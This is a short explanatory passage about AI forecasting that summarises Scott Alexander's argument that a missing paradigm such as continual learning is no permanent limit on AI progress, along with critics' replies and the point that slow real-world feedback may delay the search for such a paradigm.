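The blogger Scott Alexander argued more broadly in 2026 against relying on the idea that AI lacks some essential paradigm, such as continual learning. In his view, AI companies concentrate on scaling their current methods because those methods keep working. If progress stalled, they could all move their researchers and computing power to finding whatever was missing. This argument applies even if Byrnes is right that a frozen model can't imitate years of learning, because the companies could look for a different kind of model.

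Alexander's argument is a convincing warning against treating the limit as permanent. It is less useful for predicting when the limit will disappear, since a large search can still take a long time, and some researchers are already looking. His critics also replied that a general AI that kept learning might be what is needed for superintelligence, in which case a delay in finding it would matter a great deal.

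Slow feedback may limit this search too, because researchers may have to wait six months to learn whether an agent improves over six months with real clients. Simulated jobs would give faster results, provided agents that improve in the simulation also improve in a real office.
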